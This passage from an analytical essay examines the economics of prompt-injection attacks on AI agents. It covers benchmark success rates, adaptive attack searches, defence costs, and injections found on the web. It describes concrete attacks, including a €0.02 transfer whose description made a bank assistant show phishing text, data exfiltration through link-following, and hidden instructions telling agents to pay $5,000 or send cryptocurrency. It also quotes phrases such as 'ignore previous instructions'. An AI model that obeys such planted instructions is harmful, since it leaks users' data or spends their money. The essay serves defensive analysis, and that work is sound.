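The success rate also depends on where the model is working. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker if *p* is zero, but a result of zero may only mean that the attack was too weak. VentureBeat also reports that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The later model may have been easier to fool, or the attack may have been better.

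More recently, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of those that arise in use, up to about 2.3% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. The scenarios were not a random sample, and a new method of attack could change the result.

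Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A malicious user may therefore need fewer attempts than before, even if an attacker trying to hijack the model through a web page needs just as many or more.

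Other developers' models did worse than Anthropic's in the test that Schneier on Security quotes. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time on Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% on GPT-5.5. These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison.

### Same average, different targets

An average success rate can hide how many targets are vulnerable. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measured this with AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, files, a bank account, travel bookings and Slack messages. Each test pairs a user's task with an action the attacker wants, such as sending money. AgentDojo then checks whether the agent carried out the action, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions from its words.

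The researchers used 80 such pairs, 20 from each setting. In their most effective method, one language model writes the injected text, another scores the agent's response, and the first uses the score to revise the text. The researchers repeated this search four times and ran each resulting injection six times, because an agent may respond differently to the same text.

Against GPT-5, injections written for one exact task succeeded in 4.5% of runs, and injections designed to work across many tasks succeeded in 4.7%. Despite these similar rates, the task-specific injections succeeded at least once on only about 14% of the pairs, compared with 30% for the others. (The 30% must include the repeated runs, because four runs per pair at a 4.7% success rate could produce a success on at most 19% of the pairs.) If all 24 runs on each pair had been independent, either kind would have succeeded at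 least once on about two-thirds of the pairs.

The specialised injections worked fairly reliably on a few pairs, while the general ones worked occasionally on many. An attacker with only one attempt would do about equally well with either. With many attempts, the general injections would give access to about twice as many targets.

The experiment also shows that failure rates can differ between settings when effort is the same. Attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded most often in the Slack tasks, followed by banking, travel and office work. The rate was highest in Slack even when the researchers inserted a plain instruction and did not try to improve it. So a difference in *v* between two deployments does not prove that attackers tried harder in one. The differences here also did not follow the amount of money involved.

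### What a successful attack costs

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of attacks as well as their success rate. SecPO is a method of training a model to ignore injected instructions. The researchers tested the method on 80 AgentDojo pairs from the Slack, travel and office settings, with up to 800 attempts on each pair. A language model generated variations on earlier injections, and the search built on those that came closest to working. Each attempt ran the agent through the whole task in a fresh copy of the environment.

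The table gives results for three versions of an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and for two commercial models. Meta-SecAlign is an earlier training defence. The figures for attempts and costs are averages and medians for successful attacks only.

| Target | Cost, average (median) | Attempts, average (median) | Success within 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | $0.88 ($0.43) | 26 (13) | 81.3% |
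| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | $5.92 ($2.56) | 109 (53) | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | $34.90 ($13.20) | 227 (96) | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.68 ($0.91) | 70 (29) | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | $8.64 ($1.44) | 164 (29) | 11.3% |

With only 80 pairs, some of these differences are uncertain. SecPO's 8.8% is seven successes, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%, so the test cannot show whether SecPO or GPT-5.5 is harder to attack. Both are clearly much harder to attack than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta-SecAlign hardly reduced the number of successful attacks, but it made them almost seven times as expensive on average.

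The published costs understate what an attacker would spend, because they cover only successful searches and he can't know in advance which searches will succeed. Against the SecPO model, 73 of the 80 searches failed. If each of those used all 800 attempts, at the same cost per attempt as the successful searches, a failed search cost about $123. Including the failures, the attacker would have spent about $1,300 per success. The same rough calculation gives about $7 for the undefended model. By this measure, SecPO made a success nearly 200 times as expensive, compared with about 40 times in the published averages.

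The difference between the average and the median for GPT-5.5 gives an attacker a reason to stop early. Nine attacks succeeded, five within 29 attempts. At the rough prices used above, stopping every search after 29 attempts would have cost about $120, or around $25 per success. Continuing to 800 attempts produced four more successes for about $2,950, or roughly $740 each.

If each success is worth $100 to the attacker, he should stop after 29 attempts, having broken into 6% of his targets. If each is worth $1,000, the longer search is profitable and he breaks into 11%. The illustration with the $110 and $1,000 prizes showed the same effect, but these success rates come from a test on a real model. The prizes are still invented, and nine successes are too few to make the figures very precise.

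These costs may fall quickly. Chen and colleagues also released a version of the attack that uses cheaper models. They say that a full search of all 80 pairs with 800 attempts each costs less than $200, or about a third of a cent per attempt. They did not use this version for the success rates in the table, so it may be less effective. If it worked as well, the attacker in the earlier illustration could afford about 35,000 attempts for a prize of $110 and would succeed 99.7% of the time, so raising the prize to $1,000 would make almost no difference.

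That calculation leaves out the obstacles outside the model. The simulated attacker knows the user's request and the surrounding data, and can restart the environment after each failure without anyone noticing. A person who sends a company hundreds of forged invoices has none of these advantages, and still has to collect the money if the company pays one.

### Attackers who learn from their failures

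Many defences do well against fixed attacks, which their designers chose beforehand. An adaptive attacker sees how the defence responds and changes the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) developed adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and Chen and colleagues based their search on one of them.

Chen and colleagues also collect results from that earlier work for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded on 100% of the AgentDojo pairs when the model had no defence, 94% with PromptGuard, 90% with Model Armor and 89% with MELON. Spotlighting, which prompts the model to ignore injected instructions, only reduced the figure to 99%. The DataFilter paper discussed earlier reports that an adaptive attack overcame the defence it proposes on 83% of the pairs.

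A fixed test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. On AgentDojo, a fixed attack succeeded 2.2% of the time against the Qwen model defended with Meta-SecAlign, while the adaptive search succeeded on 78.8% of the pairs it attacked. The difference reflects two changes, because the adaptive attacker learned and also had up to 800 attempts instead of one.

Another of Chen and colleagues' tests comes closer to separating the effect of what an attacker learns from the effect of making more attempts. It involves no tools, and an attack succeeds if the model follows an instruction in text that it should only process. With Meta-SecAlign, at least one of six fixed attacks succeeded in 2.9% of cases. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model to defeat this defence and gave it ten attempts per case, and it succeeded in 94.0%. Four extra attempts can't account for such an increase,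 so nearly all of it must come from what the attacking model had learned.

That training took about 15,000 practice attempts on questions from a different dataset. The attacking model then applied what it had learned to 1,024 new cases, or roughly 15 practice attempts per case. An attacker may thus be able to train once and use the result against many targets. If so, people who deploy a low-value assistant could face an attack developed for a more valuable one, provided both assistants use the same model.

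Training an attacker is not always effective. When the researchers trained one in the same way against the SecPO version of the model, it succeeded in only 1.8% of cases. SecPO's training had included attacks that adapted to a model's responses, although the researchers used different attack methods for the final test. Newer commercial models have also improved. Chen and colleagues cite a success rate of 86% for adaptive attacks on GPT-5.2, while their own attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 11.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 had more opportunity to reason before answering, so better training may not explain all of the improvement.

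An attacker can also increase *v* without making more attempts, by paying for a better model to write the injections. Hofer and colleagues ran their attacks with either GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5-mini as the writer. With GPT-5 as the writer, the success rate against GPT-5 itself rose from 2.8% to 4.5% for injections aimed at one task, and from 0.4% to 4.7% for injections meant to work across tasks.

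Some models refuse to write attacks. In Hofer and colleagues' experiment, an attacking model sometimes produced an injection that openly warned the target not to trust it. Chen and colleagues report that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help construct attacks, while several open models, including Kimi-K3.1-Pro and GLM-5.3, did not refuse. If models keep refusing, people who cannot get around the refusals may be unable to use the most capable attacking models.

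Attackers cannot easily replace practice on the target with practice on a free model. Hofer and colleagues started with attacks found on Qwen3-4B by a gradient-based method, which needs access to a model's internal weights. They selected attacks that worked there and tried them on other models. Success rates were between about 22% and 36% on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These attacks were largely meaningless strings of characters, and the experiment did not test whether injections in ordinary language transfer better.

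Even on the same model, what an attacker learns may not apply to a different kind of work. Hofer and colleagues developed their general injections on office, banking and Slack tasks, then tried them on travel tasks that they had not used in the search. On the travel tasks, the injections worked almost as well as before against Qwen3-4B but never worked against GPT-5. If other robust models behave like GPT-5, attackers will have to do separate work for each kind of deployment, and they will be more willing to make that effort where they have more to gain.

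## How permissions and defences change with the value of a deployment

When a company gives an AI system more valuable work, it usually gives the system more access too. An assistant that summarises invoices only has to read them, but one that pays them needs supplier records, a bank account and permission to send money. The company will probably also spend more on protecting the system. Valuable deployments could therefore fail either more often or less often than others, depending on whether the extra access helps attackers more than the extra protection hinders them.

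### How access turns an injection into a loss

Suppose the recipe assistant and the payments assistant follow hidden instructions equally often. An attacker who takes over the recipe assistant gets a bad summary, but one who takes over the payments assistant can send himself money, because the company has already given it the ability to make payments. Greater access therefore raises both the attacker's gain, *G*, and the chance, *p*, that an attempt succeeds, even if the model is no easier to fool.

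*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has permission to read private data, read content that strangers may have written, and send information out. In Willison's example, a stranger e-mails someone's assistant and tells it to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. This theft would fail if the assistant lacked any one of these permissions.

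The ways an agent can send data out can be hard to spot. An agent that can load a picture from a web address can put stolen data in the address, and the request for the picture then sends the data to whoever runs the site. A link that the agent shows to the user can do the same when the user clicks it. Willison also points to a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that combined all three permissions. An agent using it could read public bug reports that an attacker might have written, read private code, and propose public changes that revealed that code.

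An agent can do harm without leaking anything, for instance by deleting files or paying the wrong person. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore uses a broader list:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can use sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties within a session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision, either by a person or through another reliable check. The table gives Meta's hypothetical examples.

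| Agent | Properties it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | It asks before booking or paying, and opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | A and C | It uses a browser without saved logins and sees little private information |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | It reads only material that has passed a filter on who wrote it |

The recipe assistant needs only the first property. The payments assistant reads invoices from outsiders, has access to the company's accounts and sends money, so it needs all three, and under Meta's rule a person would have to approve its payments. Meta acknowledges that the rule is a poor fit for some of the most sought-after uses, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

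### A two-cent transfer

An attacker may be able to exploit a bank's assistant even if the assistant cannot move money. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test by their company, the security vendor Blue41. Bunq is a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The assistant in its app answers customers' questions about their accounts.

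The attacker sent a customer €0.02 and wrote an instruction in the transfer's description field. When the customer later asked the assistant for recent transactions, it fetched the description with them and gave it to the model. The model followed the instruction and showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The message could mention real transactions because the assistant had access to the account.

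This was a vendor's proof of concept rather than a theft. It shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked or how many customers would have believed the message. Bunq changed the assistant, and Blue41 then checked with the bank that the changes had fixed the problem.

Bunq already had filters against prompt injection, and they recognised a crude attack. The text that succeeded looked much like ordinary transaction data and became dangerous only when the assistant used it to write an answer. Vissers and Van hamme recommend, among other remedies, withholding the transaction description unless the customer's question requires it. That would protect a customer who asks for a balance, but not one who asks what a payment was for.

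An assistant that reads strangers' text and private records but can only reply to its user appears to satisfy the Rule of Two. Meta says the rule does not prevent an agent from giving its user false information, which it considers a less serious outcome. But a false reply from a bank's own assistant may persuade a customer to hand over a password, taking the outside action that the agent could not.

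The test also shows that reaching a valuable system can be cheap. Transfers to 10,000 customers would cost €200, or two cents each. Each transfer would still cost thousands of times what a message earned in the spam campaign that Herley described, and the attacker would need every customer's account number and a way to collect the money. But the money from a single stolen bank login could pay for many transfers.

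### Different results from equal effort

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) is a customer-service benchmark that gave models instructions for ten roles, including airline support, a hotel front desk and a healthcare portal. None of the models had tools, so differences in access cannot explain the results. In each role, customers made ten attempts to get something that company policy did not allow. Some claimed to be managers, for example, and others split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and asked the assistant to join them.

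Zhang gave these 100 messages to GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2. Two of the models also scored each first reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support and 28% at the hotel desk. The rate was 13% to 17% for the bank, the car dealer and an electronics store's hotline, and 2% to 6% for the healthcare portal, the housing service and the second-hand marketplace.

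The choice of model made less difference than the role did. After adjusting for the role and the judge, Zhang estimated success rates from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, a fourfold range. The rate for airline support was about 14 times the rate for the healthcare portal.

The attackers made the same number of attempts in every role, so differences in persistence cannot explain the gap. However, their requests differed. The sample messages for the healthcare portal mostly ask the assistant to send medical records to outsiders, while an airline customer asks it to waive a fare difference. Models may refuse the first kind of request more readily in any role. Each rate is also based on only ten messages, and because the assistant had no tools, a "success" meant only that its reply went along with the request.

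The results don't show that models are weaker where the stakes are higher. A leaked medical record can do more harm than a waived fare, yet attacks on the healthcare portal rarely worked. If each attempt there had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 20 attempts to have the same chance as a single attempt against the airline. A difference this large could hide the effect of greater attacker effort in a comparison between industries.

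### What it pays to spend on defence

Operators can also make valuable systems harder to attack. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of how much to spend on this in 2002. In a simple version, a breach costs the defender *L*, and spending *z* on security reduces the chance of a breach to *S(z)*. The defender chooses *z* to make the total expected cost as small as possible:

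S(z) · L + z.

The best choice is to keep spending on defence until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, note that the Gordon–Loeb framework assumes diminishing returns, so each further dollar prevents less loss than the one before.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 20% chance of a breach each year without extra protection, and that every $10,000 spent on it halves the remaining chance.

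| Loss from a breach | Best yearly spending | Remaining chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | nothing | 20% |
| $1 million | about $38,000 | 1.4% |
| $10 million | about $71,000 | 0.14% |

The least valuable system isn't worth protecting, because even the first dollar spent would prevent only about 69 cents of expected loss. For the other two, worthwhile spending rises much more slowly than the possible loss, and with this kind of defence it never exceeds about 37% of the loss expected without protection. Even so, the most valuable system ends up with the lowest chance of a breach. If attackers treated all three systems alike, sensible spending on defence would make failures less common as the stakes rose.

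The example leaves out the attackers' response. A system that could lose $10 million may attract people who would never bother with the one that could lose $50,000, and they may find ways around the first few defences.

The *L* in this calculation also includes only the operator's own loss, which may be smaller than the total harm. If a bank's assistant persuades a customer to give away a password and the customer bears the loss, the bank has less reason to prevent it. Operators may then spend too little on defending systems whose failures mostly harm other people.

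### More attacks against more layers

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, calculates how much defence it takes to withstand a growing number of attacks. In his first model, an attack has to pass *n* layers, such as a password, a filter and a restriction on what a program may do. Each layer fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attacks passes every layer is

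1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time have about a 99.9% chance of stopping all of five attacks. If the number of attacks grows 100-fold to 500, six more layers are enough to keep the risk below its original level, because each added layer cuts every attack's chance of success to 43% of what it was. Lohn concludes that defenders can offset exponential growth in attacks with a small, steady increase in the number of layers.

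That conclusion depends on the attacker starting from nothing each time. Lohn also considers one who learns how to beat a layer and can then beat it whenever he returns. On average, this attacker fails

n · (1 − p) / p

times before he has passed all the layers. With ten layers that fail 43% of the time, he gets through after about 13 failures, while an attacker who learned nothing would need about 4,600 attempts. Doubling the number of layers raises the first figure to about 27 and the second to about 21 million.

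A defender can recover much of this advantage by catching the attacker in time. In Lohn's model, every failed attempt carries some risk of detection, and the defender repairs all the broken layers after each detection. With 15 layers that take about 20 attempts each to break, and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers succeeds is below 5%. Doubling the number of layers, the difficulty of each layer or the chance of detection reduces it to roughly one in 100 million. But the operator can't see the failed attempts of an attacker who practises on his own copy of an assistant.

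Layers built from language models may also fail together. The payments assistant might have a filter that reads incoming text, a model trained to ignore injections, and a second model that reviews each payment. If 1% of forged invoices contain wording that fools all three, adding more layers of the same kind may not reduce an attacker's success rate below 1%. This possibility is worth taking seriously because adaptive attacks have overcome many published defences. A payment limit in the bank's software doesn't depend on reading the invoice correctly, so it is less likely to fail for the same reason.

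### When attackers go elsewhere

Attackers can also respond to a strong defence by moving to a weaker target. When British banks started asking for a PIN instead of a signature, fraud in shops fell. But Böhme and Moore report that fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without presenting a card rose sharply. Criminals still cloned British cards, but withdrew the money abroad at machines without the new protections. The banks had correctly expected lower losses from lost and stolen cards within the UK, but they did not foresee how quickly the fraud would move.

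In Böhme and Moore's model of this pattern, the attacker knows the cost of every possible attack, while the defender has only estimates. In each round, the defender decides which threats to block, and the attacker then uses the cheapest remaining attack if it is profitable.

In a numerical example, a defender faces 25 threats. A defender who knows the attacker's costs exactly blocks 11 of them and suffers no attacks. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who must choose all defences at the start blocks 12 and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who can add defences later starts with nine and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but the return on security spending is 52.8% instead of 31.2%. Letting attackers reveal the weak points can therefore be sensible. With much greater uncertainty, the defender blocks only three threats at first and suffers attacks in 32.7% of rounds.

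Operators of new AI agents are probably closer to the uncertain defender, because they have little experience of which attacks are cheapest. Even a valuable agent may therefore start with several weaknesses that its operator doesn't know about or has decided not to fix.

Displacement also affects comparisons between deployments. If the company puts strict checks on its payments assistant, a fraudster may target the refund assistant instead, or telephone an employee. The payments assistant's failure rate then falls, but the company may lose almost as much money as before. Failures could be most common in deployments of medium value, which are valuable enough to attack but not to defend well.

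### The condition that decides the argument

For failures caused by attacks to become more common as a deployment becomes more valuable, attack effort must grow faster than effective defence. A simple formula makes this precise. Let *A* be the attack effort per case, averaged over all cases, including those that nobody attacks. Let *D* be the strength of the defence, measured by the amount of effort at which attackers would succeed in half of all cases. The share of cases lost to attackers is then

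A / (A + D).

This share corresponds to *a(s) · v(s)*, the part of the overall failure rate that comes from attacks. The share depends only on the ratio of *A* to *D*. In this invented example, a deployment starts with a ratio of 0.01 and then becomes more valuable.

| Growth in attack effort | Growth in defence | New ratio A/D | Cases lost to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.01 | 1% |
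| 100-fold | 10-fold | 0.1 | 9% |
| 100-fold | 100-fold | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 0.001 | 0.1% |

In the last three rows, attackers try equally hard, but the failure rate may rise ninefold, stay the same or fall to a tenth. So evidence that valuable systems attract more attacks doesn't show that they fail more often.

*D* measures the effect of a defence, not the resources spent on it. In Lohn's first model, going from ten layers to 16 makes the defence more than 100 times as strong, so 60% more layers can offset a 100-fold increase in attacks. Against an attacker who learns, the six extra layers add only 60% to the number of times he fails before getting through. If *D* grows by 60% while *A* grows 100-fold, attackers succeed in about 38% of cases.

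*A* and *D* can also grow at different rates because profit-seeking attackers respond to their own gains and operators to their own losses. For example, a hospital may guard a drug-dosing system heavily even though hardly anyone would attack it for money. The risk is probably greatest in systems where an attacker can gain a lot and the harm falls on someone other than the operator.

### Which defences can keep pace, and what they cost

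The model's developer provides some of the protection. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes how Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports. It then generates variations of them, which it uses to improve its filters and retrain Gemini. Gavish writes that indirect injection can't be solved once and then left alone.

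Training a model to resist attacks helps every deployment that uses it, including low-value ones such as a recipe assistant. An operator who wants extra protection for a valuable deployment has to add it, usually by restricting access, limiting payments or asking people to approve actions.

#### Narrower permissions

Removing a permission can block an attack however persuasive its text is. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting for users who are especially likely to be targets. The setting limits requests to the web and outside services, so an injected instruction has fewer ways to send data out. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* quotes OpenAI's security chief, who recommends the setting to people with an elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle.

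Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT considerably less useful. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* lists browsing, file downloads, agent mode and Deep Research, a tool for longer investigations, among the features it limits. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that hidden instructions can still affect the model's answers, and quotes OpenAI's warning that some routes for stealing data may remain.

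An attacker can succeed by finding a single route that a defence has missed. Willison describes how Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. This stopped attackers from extracting private data by telling Claude to write it into a new address. But Ayush Paul found that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site that asked Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time, so its clicks spelled out the answer. He obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links, which closed the gap but made the tool less useful for browsing.

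#### Spending limits

A spending limit reduces what an attacker can gain from each success. In the earlier example, an attempt with a forged $20,000 invoice cost $50 and was worth $200 on average. If the assistant can pay at most $4,000 on its own, the average drops to $40, which is less than the attempt costs.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing controls close to the action they restrict, so that the payment system itself enforces the limit on invoice size. A person then has to handle the larger invoices, which may be the ones the company most wanted to automate. An attacker may also be able to send several invoices that each fall below the limit, so a limit on the daily total matters as well.

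A limit on payment size does not restrict an agent to payments that are part of its job. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Even without an attacker, the agent could renew the subscription by mistake, since it may be allowed to pay that supplier and that amount. Renewing commits the company to a contract, so OpenAI recommends limiting the agent to its assigned task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

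#### Human approval

People often miss a harmful action among many harmless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its programming agent. Once per session, the experimenters replaced an ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had answered 50 or more requests.

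If invoice reviewers were as inattentive as the testers, human approval would reduce a 20% failure rate under attack to only about 17%, or to 19% after 50 requests. Reviewers might be more careful with their employer's money than the testers were on a practice project where mistakes had no consequences. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic check to replace most of these requests.

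People may review an assistant's actions better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't directly measure vigilance. Still, a company could ask for approval only when a payment is large or goes to a new account. OpenAI advises showing reviewers exactly what an action will do and where it will send something. For a payment, that means the amount and the destination account, preferably from the bank's system, since a compromised assistant might describe the payment falsely.

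Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but nobody had written those commands to fool it. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, tried the check on attacks designed to find its weaknesses, and it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. Automatic checks may therefore take over most routine approvals and leave human reviewers with the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

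Users can also undo a defence that gets in their way. OpenAI warns that controls may push people towards less supervised tools if they obstruct legitimate work. According to Anthropic, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

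## What recorded attacks on AI systems show about targeting

Most recorded attacks on AI systems are low-effort instructions on web pages, addressed to any AI system that reads them. They don't cluster around systems that control money or make valuable decisions, which is where we would expect them if attackers chose targets for what they could gain. A few attackers seem to have picked their targets, most clearly in a theft of cryptocurrency in May 2026. But these records don't show whether the attacked share, *a(s)*, rises with the stakes, because they don't include the number of attacks per deployment at different levels of value.

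### Instructions addressed to any reader

Public web pages are the easiest place to look for indirect injections. Google searched several monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, each containing two to three billion pages. Most pages with a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" were articles about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage looked out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

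Many of the injections were pranks, such as an instruction to tweet like a bird. Some site owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include extra context, some wanted AI assistants to recommend their business, and some wanted AI systems to stay away. One page contained text meant to lure AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data and some to delete files, and most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Hardly anyone used the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

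Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) covers findings that Google and the security vendor Forcepoint published in the same week of April 2026. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Google also reports that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the increase is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 to 33, for example, could easily be chance. A rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would rule out chance if the injections were independent, but they often aren't, because one site owner can put the same text on hundreds of pages. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it corrected for that.

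In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. After grouping similar matches and reviewing them, partly by hand, they accepted 12,075 as real injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

An AI agent that read pages at random would therefore meet an injection in about 0.0008% of them. The made-up attacked share in the recipe assistant example, 0.01%, was about twelve times as high. The true share could be much higher than 0.0008%, because agents don't read pages at random and the search missed injections in other languages, in images and in unfamiliar wording.

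Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers. The table shows the apparent purposes of all 15,387 injections, and an injection can have more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
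| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal secrets | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Fewer than one injection in a thousand tried to steal anything. The study counts disruption as an attack, but the people responsible were often defending their own material. Site operators wrote 81% of the Common Crawl injections, and the most common targets were programs that copy web content in bulk. A site owner who wants such a program to return random numbers gains nothing from the wealth of the program's owner. These injections raise the share of cases that are attacked, but mainly where an AI system is only collecting or summarising text.

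Most of the injections also reuse wording, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. In Forcepoint's report, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani takes shared templates as a sign of organised tooling. He suggests that one of them may be a harmless test, which attackers spread widely to find out which AI systems obey before they try anything worse. That would be the kind of low-effort filtering that the flan recipe made possible. But site owners also copy tricks from each other, and Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination. One template, an instruction to tell a story, appeared on 1,463 pages on just two hosts (roughly, two websites).

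There is also little sign that the attackers learn from failure. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the affected pages, and 66% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection. The wording may have changed, but most of the injected text they found was fixed and not addressed to any particular system.

To test whether such text works, 13 models were asked to summarise pages containing 100 different injections picked at random. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials (1.6%). Small open models did so in 4.2% of their trials and commercial models in 0.6%.

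Attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, compared with 1.1% when they left its code in. The code often shows that a passage is invisible to human readers, which may be how the models recognised it as suspicious. Some models also couldn't read the longest pages in full, so part of their apparent resistance was a failure to produce any summary.

Unlike the rates from the competitions and benchmarks described earlier, these come from real injections. But disrupting a page summary is much less likely to cause harm than disrupting an invoice payment, and the trials did not test whether a model that follows an injection when summarising would also use its tools to carry one out.

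### Requests for money

Security vendors have searched specifically for malicious pages, and some of the pages they found do contain instructions to send money. One of the ten that Sewani describes has instructions hidden in a comment in its code to open a PayPal link, send $5,000 and confirm the purchase. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports the same instructions on the same site, so the two reports describe one case. Unit 42's report appeared in early March 2026, about seven weeks before Forcepoint's, and neither names a victim.

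Sewani argues that the exact amount and step-by-step directions show that the author meant the instruction for immediate use. He may be right, but every AI system that opened the page received the request. Asking for $5,000 takes no more effort than asking for $5, so the size of the request does not show that the author chose rich targets.

The example does show why this kind of mass attack might be worth trying. If agents able to pay obeyed the $5,000 payment instruction about 0.6% of the time, as commercial models did with injections in the summarising test, each visit by such an agent would be worth about $30 to the author. The text cost almost nothing to write. There is no evidence that agents obey payment instructions that often, or that any agent with $5,000 to spend has visited the page.

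Unit 42 also found hidden text meant to make agents buy a $45 pair of running shoes, subscribe their users to a paid plan or make a donation. Sewani found a similar donation request on a different site. For both donation requests, the author had put a link to the payment company Stripe in the page's metadata, information about the page that browsers don't display.

Zscaler, another security vendor, describes two campaigns that chose their targets more carefully. In the first, a website posed as documentation for a fake Python library called requests-secure-v2 and contained instructions for AI agents to make a payment. According to SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, the attacker had filled the site with keywords so that agents searching for the library would find it. SC Media reports that Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten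 code repositories linked to similar sites. Those sites instructed agents to make small payments, for example to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis.

An attacker who sends the same request to every agent has to guess how much each may spend without approval. A small payment is more likely to fall below that limit, and the agent's owner is less likely to notice it. The attacker in this campaign seems to have wanted coding agents that could make payments, but there is no sign that he cared whose they were. If small payments from many agents are more profitable than large payments from a few, attackers will spread their attacks across the many deployments that can spend a little, as in the earlier example where cheap attacks reached the refund assistant.

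The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency. It used hidden text to instruct AI models to treat the imitation as genuine, so someone who asked an assistant for the real site might get the fake one. The people it could reach were already looking for a place to manage their money, so to some extent the campaign targeted profitable victims, although a fraudster could have built the same fake site to deceive people directly.

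### Systems chosen for the decisions they make

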